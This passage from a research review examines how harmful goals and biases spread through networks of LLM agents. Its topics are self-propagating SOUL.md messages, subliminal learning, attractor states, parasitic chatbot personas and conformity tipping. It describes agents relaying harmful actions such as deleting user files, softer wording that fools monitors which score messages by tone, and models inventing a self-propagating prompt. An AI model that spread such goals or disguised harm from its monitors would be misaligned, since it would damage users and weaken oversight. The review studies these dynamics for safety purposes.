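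Attraction theory can accommodate exact copying. Claidière and colleagues expect people to copy closely when it suits their purpose. A child learning to tie shoes does best to imitate, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe. But the result contradicts the narrower claim that trained values act as attractors, at least for these messages and models, because the receivers had been through safety training and still mostly kept the wording of the harmful instructions.

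### Small changes that help a message spread

The 20-hop runs also show the effect of slightly imperfect copying. The team held 20 meetings at each hop and erased everything but SOUL.md in between, leaving only one file to compare. They measured how much of the original remained by checking whether each six-word sequence in a surviving text also appeared in the original.

| Harmful action | What had happened to the text by hop 20 |
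|---|---|
| Tampering with a programming tool | Almost unchanged |
| Deleting a user's files | Mostly unchanged |
| Running an unknown installation script | Only part of the original remained |
| Advertising a cryptocurrency | Split into two groups, one barely resembling the original and the other drifting away gradually |

The team sorted the final texts into strains and tested each strain in 50 meetings with new agents. For the installation script and the advertisement, some altered strains infected more agents than the original. Agents made these alterations themselves while saving or passing on the text, and the versions that spread stayed in the chain. This is the process the replicator view describes, and it produced more infectious strains within 20 hops.

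One change in the successful strains was softer wording. A demand for immediate action became advice for agents in a particular situation to take the same action. In the factory example, an order to skip tonight's safety checks would become "if you're short of time tonight, it's fine to leave the safety checks", which sounds more reasonable but still leaves the machines unchecked.

A pull toward gentle language can therefore help a harmful action spread. Agents that dislike blunt orders soften them when they retell them, newcomers may accept the milder versions more often, and those versions become common. In the Price equation, this reshaping lowers the average z if z is how harsh the message sounds, but not if z is the damage done by an agent that follows the message. That damage stays the same, and the number of agents doing it may go up.

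Softer wording may not have made those strains successful. The strains differed from the original in several ways, and the team didn't test the changes one at a time, so another change could have mattered more. Chance could also explain part of the improvement. With 50 meetings and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, so the best of several equally good strains will usually look better than average.

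Chance also affects which strains survive to be tested. If half of the 20 meetings at a hop succeed, there are ten new carriers, and each gets two meetings at the next hop. A carrier then has a 25% chance of failing at both, even if its version is as good as any other. In such a small population, luck can spread a mediocre change or eliminate a good one. The split in the advertising texts might have started with one heavily edited file whose carrier happened to do well.

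Some of the later advertising texts also told readers they could change the idea or even drop it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the idea adapt, since more changes give selection more variants to act on. Inviting edits should also make the original text easier to lose, so it might help an idea in a new setting that requires different wording but hurt it where the existing wording already works.

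Selection on small changes happened on Facebook too. Among versions of the same post, those with certain standard requests to copy it were at least 1.4 times as common as those that worded the request differently. Users also carried successful phrases from one post to another. One was a taunt predicting that most readers wouldn't repost the message. Versions with the taunt averaged about 11 copies, compared with 7 for versions in general. It appeared in 144 posts, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had used it before or had a friend who had. Adamic and colleagues also found that groups could favour the version that matched their own beliefs. This is only a guess, but in a network that mixes cautious and permissive models, a polite version of a harmful goal might likewise keep spreading among the cautious models and a blunt version among the permissive ones.

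Attraction theory is compatible with these results but predicts only some of them. If agents share a preference for reasonable-sounding requests, their edits should make the texts sound more reasonable, and some did. But the theory gives no particular reason to expect two of the four texts to stay nearly the same. The altered strains also became common partly because they spread well, which is selection rather than attraction. Trained values may have influenced how the texts changed without making the outcome any safer.

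### Harmful actions understood as helpful

A trained value affects how an agent responds to a request as the agent understands it, and the agent usually has to predict the consequences from text that may be misleading. Each of the four harmful actions came with an explanation that made it seem useful or at least innocent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent that accepted the explanation was also more willing to pass the instructions on. It had no reason to refuse or soften a goal that seemed benign.

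Agents still applied their values in some of these exchanges. One newcomer, offered the cryptocurrency idea, warned that it would back out if the idea involved deceiving or manipulating anyone. After reading the full text, it decided that the idea did neither, because it only required creating a file and editing the agent's own instructions, so it adopted the idea. The newcomer judged the idea by what a single agent would do, but most of the harm from a self-propagating advertisement comes from its repetition across many machines, which no single agent sees.

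An example from Claidière and colleagues helps explain how an exact copy can still involve reconstruction. A child can learn the sound of the word "dog" by imitating it, but has to work out the meaning from context, because nobody can imitate a meaning. Similarly, when agents forward a text exactly, each receiver still has to work out what it is being asked to do. If the receivers have similar training and get the same misleading explanation, they may all arrive at the same benign reading and carry out the same harmful action.

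A monitor that judges messages by how they sound would make the same mistake. Suppose 200 agents carry an instruction to delete a user's files. Half have a version that admits the files belong to the user, and half have a version that calls the deletion routine tidying. On average, each agent with the open version passes it to 0.5 new agents, and each agent with the disguised version passes it to two. The next generation then has 50 agents with the open version and 200 with the disguised one. If the monitor scores the open version 1 and the disguised version 0, its average harm score would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the number of agents instructed to delete the files would rise from 200 to 250.

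Agents in this example refuse the version that sounds harmful much more often than the one that doesn't. Filtering therefore works by one measure, but both versions destroy the same files. An agent can catch more harmful requests that sound harmless by checking the facts before it acts, for example by finding out who owns the files, much as some agents inspected the installation script.

The goal of leaking secrets, however, never spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. A plausible reason is that leaking secrets has few innocent explanations. People clear old files off shared machines and install software that a colleague recommends, but they seldom have a good reason to send confidential information to a stranger. If this is right, trained values protect best against actions that look suspicious however the message describes them.

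The failure doesn't prove that no such goal could spread. The team's usual search also failed for the deletion idea on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they found a working version only after switching to another method. A more capable model might be harder to mislead about the consequences of an action, or it might just need a better explanation.

Attraction theory, even in the narrower version about trained values, predicts this kind of survival. Agents trained to be helpful and harmless should tend toward a helpful, harmless reading of an ambiguous request, and many of them did. The inspection agent in the factory changed the goal to fit its benign reading, so the checks went ahead, but the agents in these chains kept the action and interpreted it as benign. The theory is about what receivers come to think and say, so it can correctly predict their reading without implying that anyone is safer.

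### Traits carried below the level of meaning

Text that spreads a disguised goal must still include instructions for agents, so a careful reader has something to object to. Subliminal learning can pass on a trait without any such text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this by giving one language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and having it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then favoured the same animal.

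A model's animal preferences and its choice of numbers depend on the same weights, so a change that makes it prefer owls can also make it write some numbers slightly more often. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers adjusts its weights until it produces similar ones. If the student started with the same weights as the teacher, these adjustments also tend to reproduce the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student needs the same internal connections between preferences and outputs, because without them it cannot trace the numbers back to the right preference. This is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' finding, described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), that the effect required teacher and student to share a base model.

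More recent experiments show that this requirement is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models that differed in their initial weights, their pretraining data or both. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives their results for Pythia models. The middle column is the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the last column is the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

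| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker. There were exceptions, including a pair with neither in common where the increase reached 61 points.

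Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number had appeared. In Pythia models, the random numbers still passed on 40–92% of the preference, so much of the signal was in simple frequencies that no reader would notice. In OLMo models, the figure was 5–36%, so the order or context of the numbers probably mattered more.

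The effect isn't reliable or precise. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested when the teacher's preference came from its instructions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student often also becomes more inclined toward traits related to the teacher's.

Subliminal learning in this form changes the student's weights, which ordinary messages between agents don't do. It matters most if developers train new models on agents' writings, because a new model might pick up the disposition of the agent that wrote them even after every harmful passage is removed. Something similar can happen through conversation alone. In the six-agent network, Weckbecker and colleagues saw a hidden bias toward an animal weaken but persist. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and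 Llama-3.1-8B, both small and now old.

In the Qwen chains, the team compared the agents with others that had held similar conversations without the hidden cue. The bias was still statistically detectable in the third agent for nearly all of the ten animals tested, and in the sixth agent for three. It also persisted after rewording, which normally disrupts attacks that depend on exact text.

The evidence that harmful behaviour can spread this way is much thinner. In chains of three Qwen agents, hidden cues chosen to make the first agent more or less truthful changed the agents' average scores on a test of common misconceptions by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. Openly instructing the model to behave badly lowered its score by about 15 points. An early title of Weckbecker and colleagues' paper referred to "Viral Misalignment", but the title for the machine learning conference ICML refers to a more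 modest result, the spread of "Subliminal Biases".

Trained values offer little protection here because the receiver gets no request that it could refuse, and softening the language doesn't necessarily remove the cue. Using a variety of models gives some protection, because the link between a cue and a bias is specific to each model. But an agent that isn't affected by a cue could still repeat it to one that is. A hidden cue that creates a slight preference for lions, or for wrong answers, also conveys much less than a written goal such as a plan to disable an alarm.

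Attraction theory can accommodate subliminal transfer. The dependence on similar models resembles Sperber's example of contagious laughter, because the numbers pass on the preference only to a receiver whose weights already connect them to it. The theory also predicts that the bias will fade as each new agent's ordinary dispositions take over again. But it gave no reason to expect that a fondness for an animal could be transmitted through numbers.

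## Group pressure and recurring themes that pull elsewhere

The hope that relayed goals will become milder depends on attractors being benign and coming from safety training. Some of the strongest attractors researchers have found don't clearly meet either condition. They appear when copies of a model talk to each other without a task, and when an agent sees what the rest of its group thinks.

### Conversations between copies of a model

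In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model. Its researchers connected two copies and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

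Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Claude Opus 4 also entered the state when it had a task. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests, some of which gave the model a harmful role. In one interaction, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning darknet sites and untraceable payments but ended up writing about a gateless gate. It had dropped the harmful plan, but it might have dropped a useful one too, because it was no longer doing the task.

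Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests how this outcome could arise without anyone wanting it. A bias too slight to notice in one reply can grow large when a model keeps building on its own output. If each message were 10% more spiritual than the last on some measure, that measure would be about 17 times higher after 30 messages. This process is closer to the chains of Ren and colleagues, in which a slight preference grew into a near certainty. Chains of Bayesian learners that sample their answers settle at the prior instead.

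*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* considers this kind of conversational feedback, a preference for bliss, and the models' limitations as possible explanations for the state. One of Anthropic's results is some evidence against a preference for bliss. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Agents that exchange a few messages about a job would therefore rarely reach that stage.

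Other models drift toward different patterns. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) had several models each talk to copies of themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. Grok descended into word salad. GPT-5.2 designed systems and procedures, whatever the subject. When the researchers asked it to talk about climbing, the copies soon began advising each other on how to settle arguments about climbing grades, and they ended by repeating "Grades are local" to each other. A system prompt that banned frameworks and protocols didn't stop this, and by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. The conversation stayed on climbing only when the researchers combined the ban with the climbing topic, and even then it became extremely technical.

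These end states aren't dangerous in themselves, but safety training doesn't aim for them either. Fine-tuning seems to influence them. The same survey included OLMo, an open model with saved versions from different stages of its training. Late in the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, every conversation got stuck in a loop of polite offers to help. After the next stage, which trains on comparisons between replies, the copies wrote coding tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well, four of the five conversations ended in meditative phrases such as "We wait". Five conversations per version is a small sample, and the finished models had no single clear end state. Still, the changes suggest that training for one purpose can unintentionally shift an attractor.

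Models released after Claude Opus 4 also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, for seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the state within the first half, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly didn't. After these conversations, models that had room to improve gave safer answers to requests for hazardous scientific information, and the gain was larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. But the spiritual content may have contributed little, because the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

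Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a less welcome effect of fine-tuning when they gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive. The pretrained version scored within the human range on all three, while the fine-tuned version scored below it. They suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as more dangerous, though one pair of versions isn't enough to tell which part of fine-tuning was responsible. If they are right, safety training that makes an agent less willing to carry out a threat might also make it more likely to see one in a vague message.

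### When two different models talk

Networks of agents will often mix models, so it matters which model yields to the others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, to measure how far apart two replies were. Replies from copies of the same model tended to end up in a region characteristic of that model.

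They then paired different models and measured how far each had moved toward its partner. If a is where a model finishes with a copy of itself, b is where its partner finishes with a copy of itself, and x is where the model finishes when the two are paired, the pull is

α = (x − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|².

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A pull of 0 means the model did not move toward its partner, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. On average, paired models finished about 24% closer together than they would have on their own, though they also moved in directions that neither had taken alone.

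Partners of Claude Haiku 4.5 began commenting on the conversation itself, while partners of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Neither habit has much to do with safety. Claude Haiku 4.5's own style was little affected by its partners, but it still readily passed on harmful actions in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, so an agent can keep its own style and still do what another agent asks.

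Two models can also produce something that neither was asked for. When aryaj and colleagues paired Grok with Claude Sonnet, the two invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it, and wrote a prompt meant to bind any AI that read it. They called the prompt an "attentional virus". Claude Sonnet then said they seemed stuck in a pattern, and the conversation wound down. The pair had created a self-propagating idea without anyone selecting for one, but no third agent read the prompt, so it isn't known whether it would have spread.

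### The language of self-propagating messages

Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed similar language in the ideas they had bred, whether the subject was whales, a country's supremacy or a cryptocurrency. The messages mentioned consciousness, persistence, resonance and echoes, and called agents "nodes" that must align other nodes. If these themes had helped the messages spread, selection should have made the themes more common. To check, the team asked Kimi K2.5, which had written the originals, to write ten new messages for each idea. The team repeated this with a reworded request that left out suggestive details, such as the name SOUL.md and the fact that agents lose their context.

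| Theme | New messages, original request | New messages, reworded request | Messages that had spread well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they mainly reflect what the generating model writes when asked for a message that spreads. Talk of a coming convergence was much rarer in the successful messages, so it may even have hurt a message's chances. The figures for consciousness are less informative, because a theme present in 96% of new messages can hardly become more common. That theme also includes persistence, which a message needs to mention to survive a loss of context.

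The team found the same association in most of the models it tried besides Kimi K2.5, with Llama 3.3 a notable exception. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a possibly related convergence. When prompted to attend to their own processing, models from different families described the resulting state more similarly than they described any comparison state.

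Themes can help a message succeed even if they didn't arise through selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model remove them from existing messages while changing as little else as possible, then compared the results with rewrites that kept the themes. Removing the themes made messages less successful on average, and the drop was larger for harmful messages than for benign ones. The themes weren't essential, since the team could also breed messages that spread well without them, and one message did better after they were removed.

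The team suggests that mystical language acts as a mild jailbreak by making a harmful ideology more palatable. If so, an agent's pull toward talk of consciousness and continuity is an attractor that works against its refusals. Retelling a harmful message in mystical language would make it more likely to spread without making it safer.

The other proposed explanation is that models associate these themes with reaching out to others. To test it, the team gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B pairs of messages that promoted the same belief, one with the themes and one in plain language, and calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity. In both models, this difference resembled the activity for characters such as an oracle or an echo, and was least like the activity for characters such as a student. In Qwen, "assistant" was also among the least similar characters, so the themes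 may draw a model away from the character that fine-tuning is supposed to establish.

The researchers then added the difference to the model's activity while it worked, a technique called steering. They gave the model a passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging other agents, then asked what it wanted to do. The more strongly they steered, the more often it sent a message, until Gemma's output became incoherent. However, the themed messages may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the belief. In that case, steering would have pushed the model to share, and the themes might have had no effect. Using pairs with equally strong appeals would test whether the themes matter on their own.

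### Chatbot characters that users helped to spread

Similar themes spread outside the laboratory in 2025, mostly through people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) draws on a search of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other sites. In a typical case, a user announced that they had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT. The character was preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own awareness, and the user began posting its manifestos. Many users also shared prompts called "seeds", designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chats, and files called "spores", which let a particular character continue elsewhere. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to some such project, and describes users who tried to move a character from GPT-4o to Claude.

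Lopez compares the characters to parasites because they got their users to spread them, often while reinforcing the users' false beliefs. The comparison doesn't require the characters to intend anything. Lopez thinks that some cases were harmless and that psychosis was the exception. On the replicator view, the seeds and spores are what gets copied, and the users and models are their hosts.

Critics reply that new cases largely stopped appearing after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Lopez had traced the vast majority of cases to that model and thought it was almost the only one that produced such characters unprompted. The critics argue that if the seeds had caused the spread, they should have kept spreading on other models. In their view, GPT-4o had learned to produce vaguely spiritual talk because certain users responded well to it, and the seeds contributed little.

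The withdrawal is good evidence that the receiving model mattered more than the text, but it doesn't make the text irrelevant. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half brought out a similar character, so text could still have this effect on a model that rarely produced the character on its own. The fall in new cases is also compatible with the comparison to parasites. *Persona Parasitology* asks what that comparison predicts, and an obvious answer is that a parasite adapted to one host will decline when the host disappears. The evidence that cases stopped also comes from impressions of public posts, which would become rarer if users moved their conversations somewhere private.

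The attraction view better explains how the pattern began. There was almost no sign of it before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, and cases surged around the start of April. Because of the timing, Lopez suspected that an update to the model on 27 March caused the surge. If that is right, a routine change gave one model an attractor, and users who had never seen a seed began meeting much the same character. This attractor came from training, but it drew some users further into false beliefs.

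### When agents follow the majority

In all these cases, an agent responds to what somebody has written, but it may also respond to how many others agree. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to cats versus dogs. A group usually had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's opinion and asked it to choose which of the two opinions to support. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own previous answers.

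Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. For nearly all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply an agent responds to the majority. The number h is the model's own bias, positive if it favours the first opinion. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

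In this example, β is 2 and agents favour a safe policy over a risky one. The table shows the chance that an agent chooses the safe policy when asked, for a weaker and a stronger bias towards it.

| Agents now supporting the safe policy | Chance of choosing it, h = 0.2 | Chance of choosing it, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 77% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% |

In an evenly divided group, agents with either bias choose the safe policy most of the time, and the group moves toward it. But with the weaker bias, if support falls below about 29%, it keeps shrinking until it settles at around 6%. With the stronger bias, an agent's chance of choosing the safe policy is always higher than the policy's current support, so the group recovers from any starting point.

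A group can get stuck against its own bias if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, which falls between the two biases in the table. For β = 3 it rises to about 0.43, so agents that conform more need a stronger bias to be safe from this trap.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side opposite their bias. The formula correctly distinguished the opinion pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they recovered. More than 60% of the pairs were at risk for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The other models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen models, and none of the nine is close to the current frontier. A stronger model isn't necessarily safer, because the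 team found that more advanced models tend to follow the majority more closely.

An attacker can also push a group into the trap with agents that never change their minds. If there are r of these for every ordinary agent, the overall balance settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)] + r(s − m),

with s equal to 1 or −1 depending on which opinion they hold. At a certain r, the state that the ordinary agents prefer ceases to exist and the group tips over. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, this happens at r ≈ 0.4, or 20 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones. The attacker can then withdraw them, and the group will stay where it is. With h = 0.3, tipping takes about 27, and the group returns to the safe policy after they leave.

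In the experiments, 35 stubborn agents permanently reversed the opinion of a group of 50 running Gemma 3 27B on a question about gender and sex classification, but on renewable energy even 225 produced only a temporary change. For some opinion pairs, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the ordinary one was enough. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a similar threshold in populations of up to 10,000 Qwen agents, where a committed minority could replace a convention such as "Green" with "Red". In large populations, the size of the minority needed was close to what this kind of calculation predicts.

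In this work, "misaligned" describes a group that settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The set-up favours conformity, because an agent that sees only a list of names and opinions has little else to base its choice on. De Marzo and colleagues didn't test a choice between carrying out a harmful order and refusing it, where a well-trained model might have a bias too strong for any majority to overcome. An agent with notes about its own views might also be harder to sway.

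Even so, the result weakens a common inference from tests of single agents, because an agent can prefer the safe policy whenever researchers test it alone and still join an unsafe majority. It also changes the calculation of how ideas spread, which assumed that each meeting passes on an idea with the same probability. If agents conform, that probability rises with the number of carriers they can see, so an idea that dies out when it starts with one carrier could persist once most agents hold it. Fabricated support might be enough, since agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few very active accounts can make an opinion look widely held.

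### A few agents that spread cooperation

The same social influence can spread good behaviour. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two teams of five repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In an ordinary round, each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Defecting therefore always earns a team more in that round, but both teams do best over the whole game by cooperating. Before each choice, team members argue in turn and then vote.

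The researchers created a "seed agent" by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi K2. They kept only examples that appealed to the common good and not to revenge or immediate results. In versions of the game that the seed hadn't seen in training, a team of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with a seed raised this to 62.2%. A single seed also increased cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents, from roughly 65% to 92%, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on Mistral Small 3.1.

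With more seeds, cooperation reached 95.6%, but three seeds can win a vote among five without persuading anyone, so the real evidence of spread comes from teams with one or two seeds. On teams with one seed, Hsing and colleagues counted 61 ordinary votes that moved toward cooperation after the discussion and 28 that moved away.

To see whether the seeds' arguments mattered, the researchers let them state only how they would vote. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. This is fair evidence that the arguments were persuasive, though the restriction may also have changed the seeds' own behavior. Even with four restricted seeds, cooperation was only 50%, which is hard to explain if all four kept voting to cooperate.

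One seed among five is a minority, so conformity works against it until it has won over some teammates. This may explain why bare votes had so little effect here, even though bare opinions were enough to sway agents in the conformity experiments. The seeds' effect also depended partly on their continued presence. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary agents after cooperation had become stable, the teams didn't fully keep the habit.

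In a separate survival simulation, agents with the seed's training completed 91.5% of their trades, while untrained agents completed 21.6%, even though both groups had instructions to exploit others. But all 100 agents in the successful group had the training, so the result shows that the training carried over to a new setting, but doesn't show that cooperation spread from a few agents to the rest.

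The seed learned to argue for cooperation by answering objections and building on teammates' arguments, but a developer could use the same method to train a seed to argue for defecting. Hsing and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know whether ordinary agents would resist a seed that argued for exploitation any better than they resisted one that argued for the common good.
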